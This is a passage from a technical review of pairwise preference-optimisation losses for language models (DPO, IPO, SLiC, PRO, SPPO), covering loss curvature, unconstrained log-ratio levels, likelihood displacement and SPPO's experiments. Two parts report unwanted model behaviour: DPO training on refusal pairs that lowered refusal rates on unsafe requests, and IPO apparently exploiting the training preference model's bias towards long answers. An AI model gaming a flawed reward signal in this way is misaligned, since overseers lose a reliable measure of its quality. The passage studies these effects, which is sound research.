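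*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO's uniform target gap exaggerates the difference between two nearly equal responses and understates a large one. This is true when each pair has only one label. But if a close pair receives many judgements, their disagreement pulls the average target, (2p − 1)/(2τ), towards zero.

DPO gets no more information from a single label. An infinite gap minimises its loss on every such pair, so the gap it reaches depends on how easily the model separates the two responses and when training stops. REBEL's reward-based targets avoid the problem, but they require a score for every response, and errors in the scores carry over directly into the targets.

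### A family of pairwise losses

DPO, IPO and SLiC all have losses of the form f(β·d). *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) takes further choices of f from work on binary classification. It requires f to be decreasing at zero, so that training starts by widening the gap in favour of the preferred response. The table gives −f′(z), which measures how strongly each loss pushes the gap wider, at several values of z = β·d.

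| Loss | f(z) | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 7.39 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 6 | 2 | −2 | −8 |

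When the model already ranks a pair correctly by a wide margin, only the squared loss acts to reduce that margin. The hinge and truncated squared losses have zero gradient on such pairs. The Savage loss is unusual in that its gradient is also small on badly misordered pairs, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels.

Close to the reference policy, the smooth losses in the family resemble IPO. For a small gap,

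f(β·d) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·β·d + ½·f″(0)·β²·d².

The linear term rewards a wider gap d, and the quadratic term penalises it. Their sum is smallest at d = 1/β for the squared loss and d = 2/β for the logistic loss, so by this approximation DPO needs about twice IPO's β to reach its minimum at the same gap.

Tang and colleagues trained models to summarise text with all six losses over a wide range of β, for 20,000 steps each. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to measure true quality. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and it peaked at a similar level and a similar KL divergence for every loss. The squared and truncated squared losses did best at β of about 1 and the others at about 10, a larger difference than the approximation predicts. The approximation also groups the exponential loss with the squared loss, but the exponential loss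 did best at β of about 10, so the shape of the loss curve far from zero must matter too.

In a separate comparison, a prompted PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries against those of the reference policy. The losses again performed about equally well, and the best β was between 0.1 and 1 for all of them. On this evidence, the choice of β matters more than the choice between logistic and squared loss.

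Tang and colleagues' warning about pairwise losses also applies to IPO. The gradient of the KL penalty equals the gradient of half the squared log-ratio, averaged over responses from the current model. A pairwise loss instead penalises gaps between the log-ratios of responses in the dataset. In their summarisation runs, the dataset penalty and the KL divergence moved together when β was large but not when it was small. A finite gap on the training pairs therefore does not guarantee a small KL divergence.

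Squaring the loss is not enough to keep the log-ratio gap finite either. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) derives losses that have the same optimal policy as DPO but weight pairs differently. One of them uses a squared error on the odds, e^(−β·d), rather than on the log-ratio gap. Its optimal β·d is still log(p/(1 − p)), so it has no finite minimum when a pair is always labelled the same way (p = 1). On such a pair, its gradient even grows as the gap widens, reaching a magnitude of about 297 at β·d = 5, compared with 0.007 for DPO. IPO's gap is finite because it combines a squared loss with a finite target for the log-ratios themselves.

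Kim and colleagues report that losses from their family improved on DPO in both win rate and response diversity when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue. Changing the weights alone can evidently affect the result, even when the ideal policy stays the same. They attribute this to limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation, which stop real training from reaching that policy.

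### Curvature and coverage

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, ICML 2025) argues for the squared loss on the basis of its curvature, which is how quickly the loss rises as the gap moves away from its best value. If the best β·d for a pair is 7 and the model has reached only 5, the logistic loss on a correctly labelled example is just 0.006 higher than it would be at 7. A squared loss centred on 7 would be higher by 4. Training can therefore bring the logistic loss very close to its minimum and still leave large errors in the policy.

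Their theorem turns this into a bound. Let ε be the amount by which the trained policy's average loss exceeds the minimum, c the curvature, and R a limit on the size of the gaps. The coverage constant C compares errors on the best policy's responses with errors on the dataset's responses. It need be no larger than the highest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability in the data, which is 2.6 in the three-response example if the data come from the reference policy. Apart from small numerical factors, Agarwal and colleagues show that the average of KL(π* ‖ π) is at most

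√(ε/c) + √(C·ε/c) + ½·e^R·C·ε/c.

The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere. The logistic loss has curvature p(1 − p) with respect to β·d at its minimum, which is 0.16 at p = 0.8 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. Changing the loss does not improve C, so poor coverage hurts both methods.

The theorem assumes that a single policy can match the best gap for every pair. Under the logistic loss, this holds if the Bradley–Terry model is true and the policy model is flexible enough. Under the squared loss, preference probabilities would have to rise linearly with the difference in reward, which Agarwal and colleagues admit is less realistic. For example, if A beats B 90 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, a linear relationship would give A a 130 per cent chance of beating C.

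The bound is also too large to predict how much trouble flat losses cause in language models, though the theorem does give a reason to expect some. The assumptions require R to be at least four times the magnitude of any log-probability. A 30-token summary whose tokens each have a probability of about 0.37 has a log-probability of −30, so R would be at least 120, and e^R would make the bound useless for either loss.

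### The summarisation experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, with a 770-million-parameter T5 model. They trained it for 20,000 steps on batches of 32 pairs. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, instructed to favour very short, high-quality summaries, compared the trained model's summaries with the starting model's.

With the logistic loss (DPO), the preference for the trained model peaked at 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss (IPO), it peaked after a similar number of steps and stayed fairly stable. By the end of training, the average gap was 73.2 nats for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The curvature at those gaps, per unit of β·d, was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for IPO. Removing the reference policy from the squared loss made the summaries slightly but consistently worse.

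The difference in gaps comes partly from the settings. Agarwal and colleagues tried β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They chose 0.1 for the logistic loss, where it did best, and showed the squared loss at 0.5, having seen little difference between the three. DPO's gap of 73.2 nats corresponds to a β·d of 7.3, which would be a gap of 14.6 nats at β = 0.5. Every run also included a small additional KL penalty (coefficient 0.005), which did not prevent the collapse.

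The learning rate may explain why this result differs so much from that of Tang and colleagues, who found the two losses nearly equal on the same kind of task. Agarwal and colleagues raised the learning rate to 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, and the logistic runs peaked just as it reached that value. Tang and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, tried values of β up to 100, and compared the losses at their best checkpoints. Models trained with the squared loss may therefore degrade less under long or aggressive training, but be no better than logistic ones when both losses are well tuned and training is stopped in time.

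## What does cancelling the constant leave undetermined?

DPO, IPO and REBEL use only the difference between two log-ratios. If training multiplies the probabilities of both responses by the same factor M, however large or small, each log-ratio increases by log M and the losses stay the same. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* makes this point for DPO and extends it to IPO. A finite target fixes the difference between the two log-ratios, but both can still rise or fall together.

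Suppose people compare only A and C in the three-response example. At β = 0.5, the log-ratios of A and C should differ by 2 nats, and a squared loss on the difference is zero whenever they do. The optimal policy, (0.529, 0.292, 0.179), meets that condition, but so does (0.075, 0.900, 0.025), allowing for rounding. The second policy lowers A's probability from 0.2 to 0.075, although A has the highest reward, and gives 90 per cent of the probability to B, which is in none of the comparisons. B could have any probability between 0 and 1, as long as A and C divide the rest in a ratio of about 3 to 1.

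The policy that favours B has an average reward of 0.525 and a KL divergence of 0.840 nats, so its value on the original objective is 0.105. The optimal policy has a value of 0.514, and the reference policy, where training starts, has a value of 0.35. Training can therefore reach zero loss and still leave the model with a lower value than it had at the start.

### Which comparisons would be enough?

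If a second comparison also puts B's log-ratio 1 nat below A's, only the optimal policy fits. In general, the responses and comparisons form a graph, with a point for each response and a line for each comparison. If the lines connect all the points into one piece, the comparisons fix every difference between log-ratios, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 fixes the one remaining number. If the graph has k separate pieces, k − 1 numbers stay free. With only the line between A and C, there are two pieces, and B's probability is the free number.

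Connecting N responses takes at least N − 1 comparisons. A prompt with 10^500 possible responses would need about 10^500 comparisons, but a typical preference dataset has one per prompt.

Theorists usually state the condition in terms of coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that methods like DPO, trained on a fixed dataset, converge to the optimal policy if and only if the data cover everything that the policies under consideration might produce. Online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. This fits the example, where a policy that moved towards B would start to produce B, and the KL penalty on those samples would hold it back. The paper also proposes a hybrid, HyPO, which learns preferences from the fixed pairs and computes the KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples.

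Even full coverage may not be enough if the target is not realisable, meaning the model cannot represent it exactly. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which DPO can move the policy the right way, the wrong way or not at all, even with perfect optimisation, depending on how often people compare each pair.

A real model computes the probabilities of all its responses from the same weights, so a training step that changes the probabilities of two responses also changes those of many others. Training ends at one policy, but the loss is the same for all the tied policies, so which one it reaches depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.

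### How bad can a minimum be?

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses DPO when the policy has a separate parameter for every response and no response appears twice in the dataset. Any policy then minimises the loss if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a nonzero probability, so nearly all the probability can go to text that nobody rated. A larger β does not prevent this, as with any pair where every rater prefers the same response.

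The setting is artificial, but Fisch and colleagues argue that practice resembles it, since datasets have one or a few judgements per pair and models have billions of parameters. Their remedy starts with a separate reward model and fits differences between its rewards by squared error, much as REBEL does. This gives the rejected responses finite targets. But the method matches RLHF only if the dataset is diverse enough, because fitting a finite gap within each pair doesn't determine the gaps between groups of responses that no comparisons link.

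Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy RLHF can reach from a given dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached by RLHF. Their counterexample has three responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and one comparison, which the first response wins. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimises the DPO loss, but RLHF cannot produce it because its optimal policy gives zero probability to any response with zero reference probability.

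The counterexample depends on that zero probability, but a language model assigns every string a positive probability. In that case, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, which fits the judgements equally well. Training a reward model on one pair doesn't prevent it from overrating an unseen response either. RLHF's practical advantage must therefore come from how reward models generalise and from the KL penalty on fresh samples.

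Xu and colleagues saw something like this in a small test with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one unrated response from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

### Likelihood displacement

In trained language models, the two log-ratios often fall together. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

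Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had reported the drop in the preferred response's probability earlier in 2024, in *Smaug*. They suspected that pairs of nearly identical texts caused it, and proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty to prevent it. Other proposed explanations were limited model capacity, the many examples and tokens in a real dataset, and the supervised training that comes before DPO.

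Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications by training each model on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. Each prompt was a statement to agree or disagree with. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during DPO training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
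| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | a variant of "No"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "Sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

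Some of these drops are harmless, since a variant may differ only by a capital letter or a leading space. Others reverse the answer, which happened when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings. The results were similar with IPO and in models without prior supervised training.

### Why similar responses fall together

A language model scores each next token by taking the dot product of a hidden vector, which represents the text so far, and the token's output vector. When the preferred and rejected responses are single tokens, a preference step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two vectors have in common, so the step may raise other tokens' scores more than the preferred token's.

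In a made-up example with two-component vectors, "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 2). A step equal to this difference changes the score of "No" by 0, of "Never" by −5 and of "Yes" by +4. If their probabilities were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, they become 0.25, 0.0001 and 0.75. The gap between the scores of "No" and "Never" widens by 5 nats, as intended, but "Yes" is now the most likely of the three.

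For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure from the hidden vectors. Add up the hidden vectors at every position of the preferred response to get H_w, and do the same for the rejected response to get H_l. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The derivation assumes that the hidden vectors can be adjusted freely, which is not true in a real network, so the score needed testing. Razin and colleagues trained three models on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, grouped by CHES score. The probability of the preferred responses always fell further in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Pal and colleagues had suspected that the number of edits separating the two responses mattered, but it did not predict the fall. However, CHES partly tracks length, because high-scoring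 pairs tend to have a longer rejected response.

Most worryingly, DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when it is trained to prefer refusals. Razin and colleagues used two chat models that already refused most such requests. They had each model write two answers to every request, then trained it on its own pairs. On the training prompts, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Results on held-out prompts were similar. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, much like "No" and "Never".

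Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rates. Adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The models were small and trained only to refuse, and Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well.

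Later studies mostly refine this account. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one gradient step on a single independent pair raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The paper tentatively attributes displacement in larger datasets to spillover between related responses. That explanation is compatible with Razin and colleagues' single-prompt results, in which the paired tokens were often related. According to *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), DPO raises a response's probability when the model underrates it relative to the alternatives in the data.

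DPO seems particularly likely to harm performance in mathematics, because few responses to a problem are correct. When a correct solution becomes less probable, most of the lost probability will go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

### When a fall is correct

Some fall is unavoidable, and the ideal target itself requires it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, average the log-ratio over responses from the reference policy:

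E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The right-hand side is zero if training changes nothing and negative otherwise, so any change lowers the average. In the three-response example, it is −0.327 nats at the optimum.

This concerns all responses from the reference policy, but it can apply to the preferred responses in particular, because the reference policy is often a model fine-tuned on them. If the fine-tuning works perfectly, the preferred responses are samples from π_ref, so their average log-ratio must fall too. In an experiment on Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both fell when supervised fine-tuning came first. Without it, those of the preferred responses stayed above zero. Supervised fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, however, because displacement also occurred without it in the single-token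 experiments.

The target can require preferred responses to lose probability even when they are better than average. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, a response of average reward has a target of −50 nats. Suppose the reference policy writes both responses and the judge always picks the one with the higher reward. The winner's reward is then on average 0.56 above the mean, which raises its average target only to −44 nats. The winner's average target is negative whenever β is below about 0.89.

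A falling curve for the preferred responses is therefore weak evidence of failure. In one experimental setting, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63 per cent of the preferred responses that fell in the first epoch (pass through the data) kept falling in each of the next three. Its remedy, SquaredPO, strengthens the regularisation on a preferred response as it falls. However, a response would also decline steadily on the way to a target of −44 nats. A rising curve doesn't guarantee success either. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which the preferred responses gained probability, but so did the outputs that had been most likely before training, which nobody had preferred.

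It matters where the probability goes. In the example, the target requires A to rise and B to fall slightly, so the policy with B at 0.9 is wrong about both. The refusal results are also inconsistent with the optimal policy, which multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with reward. If every refusal has a higher reward than every compliant answer, the total probability of refusing cannot fall, although some refusals may lose probability to better ones. When both answers in a pair are refusals, the pair gives no information about how compliant answers compare with them, so compliant answers are in the same position as B.

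### Putting the unrated responses back

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call the missing information likelihood underdetermination and trace it to one part of DPO's loss. Write z for β times the gap between the preferred and rejected log-ratios. Then

−log σ(z) = −z/2 − ½·(log σ(z) + log σ(−z)).

The first part pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down. The second is smallest when z is 0, so it pulls the two log-ratios towards each other. Swapping the two responses doesn't change the second part, so it needs no human judgement and can be computed on any pair of responses, rated or not. DPO computes it only on the rated pairs.

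Guo and colleagues show that the levels are no longer free if the second part covers all possible responses and an optimum exists. The optimum multiplies the reference probability of every unrated response by the same constant C. Responses that win more than they lose get a factor larger than C, and those that lose more get a smaller one. With one pair per prompt, the winner has the largest factor, so its probability must rise above its reference value because the probabilities add up to one.

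In a version for preference pairs, the method amounts to DPO with invented ties between each unrated response and every other response. Suppose A beats C and B ties with both, all with equal weight. At β = 0.5, the only solution gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.689, 0.228 and 0.084. A's probability now rises, and B's cannot grow unchecked. The result still differs from the true optimum, because the ties are only a guess about B and a single judgement overstates how reliably A beats C.

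Nobody can list all the unrated responses, so Guo and colleagues combine them into one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the rated responses. The resulting method, PRO, takes little more computation than DPO, but it controls only the total probability of the hyper response. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor loss, since most unrated responses start with tiny probabilities. That is less reassuring for unsafe requests, where the hyper response includes both refusals and compliant answers, and probability can still move from one group to the other.

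There is a further catch for long responses. A 50-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a probability of about 10^−15, so the hyper response has practically all the probability before and after training. Its log-ratio stays near zero, C stays near 1, and a response that wins its only comparison must end up above its reference probability. At β = 0.1 in the normal example, the ideal target for an average winner is 44 nats below it. PRO therefore replaces a free level with one close to the reference policy, which prevents drift but does not recover log Z. (SPPO also pins absolute levels, by fitting each response separately.)

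Guo and colleagues report that PRO raised the probabilities of preferred responses. They also trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with β = 0.1. Answers became much longer and won fewer comparisons as DPO training went on, while length and win rate stayed roughly level under PRO. But average answer length also grew from 113.6 to 235.6 under KTO, which does not compare pairs, and its win rate fell by 6.64 per cent. So underdetermination is probably not the only cause of the growth in length.

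With the best β for each method, a Mistral 7B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 29.0 on the instruction-following test IFEval using the pairwise version of PRO and 19.2 using DPO. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, pairwise PRO won 20.2 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 18.4 per cent after a correction for length. Without the correction, they won 19.6 and 19.8 per cent. KTO and NCA, which do not compare pairs, also beat DPO on IFEval, scoring 25.7 and 26.4. This fits the idea that DPO's free level was partly responsible for its lower score.

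PRO's extra control, a weight α on the regularising part, can greatly affect its win rate. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99 per cent of the desired responses from the Anthropic data, the version of PRO for single responses won only 5.57 per cent of comparisons at the β that had worked best on the full data. Raising β did not solve the problem. Increasing α from 2.5 to 17.5 raised the win rate to 57.21 per cent, higher than the 53.37 per cent from the full dataset.

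## How does self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) avoid comparing pairs?

SPPO gives every response its own target log-ratio, so it fixes the overall level of the log-ratios, which DPO and IPO leave undetermined. A preference model still compares responses two at a time, but SPPO averages those comparisons into a win rate for each response, and its loss then treats the responses separately.

### From a game to a regression

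Wu and colleagues wanted a method that works even when preferences are cyclic, so they describe alignment as a game between two policies. Both policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the probability, under the preference model, that its answer beats the other's. The goal is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time, which is a Nash equilibrium of this game. If answer A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, no single answer is best, and the equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third.

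The multiplicative weights update, an algorithm from the 1990s, approaches such an equilibrium in rounds. In each round the policy plays against a copy of itself. Let P(y) be the probability that y beats a random response from the current policy π_t. The next policy is

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp(P(y)/β) / Z(x).

This has the same form as π*, with the win rate as the reward and the current policy as the reference. Taking logarithms gives the target equation

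ℓ(y) = P(y)/β − log Z(x).

IPO would now subtract the equation for a second response. Wu and colleagues instead fit the equation as it stands, by minimising the average over responses from π_t of

(ℓ(y) − P(y)/β + log Z(x))².

With the exact log Z, this is the mean squared difference between the trained policy's log-probabilities and those of π_{t+1}.

Neither P(y) nor Z(x) is available exactly. For P(y), Wu and colleagues sample K responses per prompt and average each one's probability of winning against all K, counting the comparison with itself as a tie. They could estimate Z(x) in a similar way, but with B additional responses this would take about K·B more comparisons for every prompt. To avoid that cost they set log Z to 1/(2β), which is η/2 in their notation, and the loss becomes

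(ℓ(y) − (P(y) − ½)/β)².

A response that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability. One that wins more should gain, and one that wins less should lose.

### Where η/2 comes from

The appendix to the SPPO paper works out log Z under two opposite assumptions about preferences. In the disordered case, a coin toss decides which response in each pair always wins. As the number of responses grows, every win rate approaches ½, so log Z approaches η/2. In the strictly ordered case, the responses form a ranking and the higher one always wins. The win rates then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for large η, log Z is close to η (993 at η = 1000). Wu and colleagues chose η/2 because irrational and cyclic preferences were part of their motivation. They add that tuning the coefficient could improve results.

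η/2 is also the lowest value that log Z can have. β log Z is never below the average reward, which here is the average win rate, ½. The two are equal only if every response the policy can produce has a win rate of exactly ½. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the win rates are 0.652, 0.537 and 0.417, and log Z is 1.017 instead of 1. The targets for A, B and C come out at 0.305, 0.073 and −0.166. A policy that met all three would have probabilities adding up to 1.018, so no policy can.

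An error of 0.017 nats is negligible, but the error grows quickly as β falls. Wu and colleagues used η = 1000, or β = 0.001. With the same win rates, log Z is then 650.7 and the fixed constant is 500, so the error is 150.7 nats.

The coin-toss assumption does not give a log Z of 500 at this setting either, unless the sample is very large. The appendix's algebra drops a factor of two, which does not affect the limit. With that factor restored, its argument gives a log Z that exceeds η/2 by about η²/(8K) when K is large. Getting within 1 nat of η/2 at η = 1000 would take about 125,000 responses per prompt, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled five. In a coin-toss tournament among five responses, the best one nearly always has a win rate of 0.7 or 0.9, so log Z over the sample is close to 700 or 900.

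Wu and colleagues treat the constant as a baseline, a number that policy-gradient methods subtract from the reward to reduce noise. A baseline need not be exact, and they do not claim that this one is accurate, but they list as a limitation that it helps only when it is close to the true value.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Wu and colleagues prove that their method approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds. They measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which is zero when no opponent can beat the policy more than half the time. The proof assumes that the model can represent each round's target policy exactly and that the loss uses the true log Z and exact win rates. It therefore does not cover the loss they use in their experiments, which has η/2 in place of log Z.

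Two other conditions differ from practice. The guarantee is for a mixture of the policies from all rounds, whereas the experiments evaluate the latest policy. The guarantee also requires η to shrink in proportion to 1/√T. At η = 1000 and three rounds, the inequality in the proof gives a lower bound on the mixture's win rate against any opponent of 0.05 per cent minus a further term for the opponent's KL divergence from the starting policy, which is too low to guarantee anything in practice.

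### IPO plus one more term

Suppose only two responses are available, and the label says that y_w beats y_l. Write a and b for their implicit rewards, β·ℓ(y_w) and β·ℓ(y_l). In these units, SPPO's targets are ½ and −½, and its loss on the pair is

(a − ½)² + (b + ½)².

In the same units IPO's loss is (a − b − 1)². Wu and colleagues point out that SPPO asks for the same gap of 1 and also says where each of the two values should be. A little algebra makes the relation exact:

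(a − ½)² + (b + ½)² = ½·(a − b − 1)² + ½·(a + b)².

On such a pair, SPPO's loss is half of IPO's loss plus a term that pulls the sum of the two implicit rewards towards zero.

This extra term removes the ambiguity when people have compared only A and C. At β = 0.5, IPO's loss was almost zero both for the optimal policy and for one that gave B a probability of 0.9. SPPO's loss on a labelled win for A is zero only if A's log-ratio is +1 and C's is −1, which gives the policy (0.544, 0.272, 0.184). The policy with B at 0.9 has a loss of about 1.98, and nearly all of it comes from the term in a + b.

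He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, write SPPO's pair loss with log Z left in it. If c stands for β log Z, the targets are 1 − c and −c, and the decomposition becomes

½·(a − b − 1)² + ½·(a + b − (1 − 2c))².

The constant c appears only in the second term. A different guess for it shifts both targets by the same amount, so the desired gap between them stays the same. For example, with five strictly ordered responses and η = 1000, log Z over the sample is 898. Using that value would give the best and worst responses targets of +1.6 and −798 nats, whereas SPPO's constant gives them +400 and −400. The gap is 800 nats in both cases.

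SPPO's constant also makes the targets average zero over responses from the current policy. But any change to the policy makes the average log-ratio over those responses negative, so a model can't move towards the winning responses and match every target.

### Targets that no policy can reach

With a hard label and η = 1000, the two targets are +500 and −500 nats. In the experiments, the targets lie between −400 and +400 because each response ties with itself, which limits the highest possible win rate among five responses to 0.9.

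Most of the positive targets cannot be reached. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a log-ratio cannot exceed −log π_t(y|x). If a response has 400 tokens with a typical probability of 0.7 each, its log-probability is about −143, and even a model that always produced this response would have a log-ratio of only about 143. A target of −400 is reachable in principle, since a log-probability can fall without limit, but a short fine-tuning run is unlikely to lower it that much.

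These settings suggest that SPPO in practice pushes the log-probability of each response up or down with an almost constant weight, proportional to how far the win rate is from ½, though Wu and colleagues did not measure this. The gradient of the squared loss is 2·(ℓ − t)·∇log π(y|x), where t is the target. When t is 400 and ℓ has moved by 10 nats, the regression is still far from a fit, and the factor ℓ − t has changed by only 2.5 per cent. The value of η therefore mostly scales the whole gradient, and Adam would largely cancel that scaling.

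The training schedule probably led to only small changes in the model. Each round used about 20,000 prompts in batches of 64, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The schedule covered 18 epochs, with a warm-up over the first tenth, but Wu and colleagues took the model from the end of the first epoch. By then it had received roughly 310 updates, all before the learning rate reached its peak.

If this reading is right, the term that distinguishes SPPO from IPO has almost no effect. Suppose training has lowered the winner's log-probability by 10 nats and the loser's by 30, a case of likelihood displacement. At β = 0.001, a is −0.01 and b is −0.03. The derivatives of the loss with respect to a and b are then −1.02 and 0.94, so the loss still pushes the winner up and the loser down with nearly equal force, as IPO would. At β = 0.1, the derivatives would be −3 and −5, and the loss would push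 both responses back up. The algebra guarantees that SPPO opposes displacement, but at β = 0.001 (η = 1000) the force is weak until the log-ratios have moved by hundreds of nats.

SPPO still differs from IPO in one way from the start. It estimates each win rate over five responses, so the two weights in a pair can differ. A winner with a win rate of 0.8 and a loser with a win rate of 0.1 have targets of +300 and −400, so the loss pushes the loser down harder than it pushes the winner up.

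### The experiments

Wu and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, without its responses, and split them into three parts, one for each round. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which generated five responses to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, then compared the five. Only the best and worst were used for training, each with its estimated win rate, so the data still came in pairs even though the loss treats responses separately. Wu and colleagues trained DPO and IPO in the same way with their own losses, and tuned all three methods using PairRM's judgements on held-out prompts.

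The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The table gives length-corrected win rates in per cent, with the average answer length in characters in brackets. The starting model scored 17.11 per cent, with an average length of 1,676 characters.

| Round | DPO | IPO | SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.81 (1,723) | 23.78 (1,693) | 24.79 (1,855) |
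| 2 | 24.23 (2,028) | 21.08 (2,660) | 26.89 (2,019) |
| 3 | 22.30 (2,189) | 20.06 (2,760) | 28.53 (2,163) |

After one round the three methods are about equal, since a win rate near 25 per cent on 805 prompts has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. SPPO then kept improving while the other two declined. Its round-three score is 6.2 points above DPO's and 8.5 above IPO's, and 4.3 and 4.8 points above their respective best scores. A public model from Snorkel, trained from the same starting model with three rounds of DPO using PairRM, scored 26.39, which cuts SPPO's lead over DPO to 2.1 points. The paper's text gives IPO's score as 25.45, which is higher than any IPO entry in its table.

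SPPO also did better than IPO and DPO outside chat. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model scored 41.93 per cent. After three rounds SPPO scored 42.68, IPO 37.45 and DPO 32.30. The IPO and DPO declines are consistent with the pairwise losses lowering the probability of correct solutions, but Wu and colleagues report no log-probabilities to confirm this. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations marked out of ten, SPPO fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after one round and recovered to 7.59 by the third, compared with 7.09 for DPO.

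Unlike GPT-4 Turbo, PairRM ranked IPO above SPPO in the third and final round, after ranking SPPO higher in the first two. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long answers, and the growth in IPO's answers from 1,693 to 2,660 characters supports this. But PairRM was also the training signal, so by the third round IPO had done better at what both methods were optimising. SPPO's advantage on AlpacaEval may come largely from exploiting PairRM's flaws less.

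The comparison can't isolate which part of SPPO led to its better results. SPPO used win rates averaged over five answers, while DPO and IPO used hard labels. Each method also had its own tuned settings, possibly including quite different values of β.

The DPO baseline may also have been weak. He et al., two of whom also worked on SPPO, later fine-tuned the same Mistral model with their own version of iterative DPO. Their accelerated method scored 31.73 on AlpacaEval after three rounds, 1.78 points above their DPO run, so that run scored 29.95. This beats the SPPO paper's DPO baseline by more than SPPO did.

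No experiment in the main text varies the constant. The ablation reduces the number of responses used to estimate each win rate from five to two, with the pair still chosen from five. At round three, the corrected score fell only from 28.53 to 28.26, although the uncorrected win rate fell from 31.02 to 28.22. With two responses, the highest possible win rate estimate is 0.75, so the largest target drops from 400 to 250 nats. The corrected score changed little despite this large cut, which fits the view that the targets act as weights and the model never gets near them.

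Wu and colleagues also ran SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the corrected score rose from 22.92 to 38.77 over three rounds. They did not report DPO or IPO results for that model.

### RSPO: a pull towards the original model

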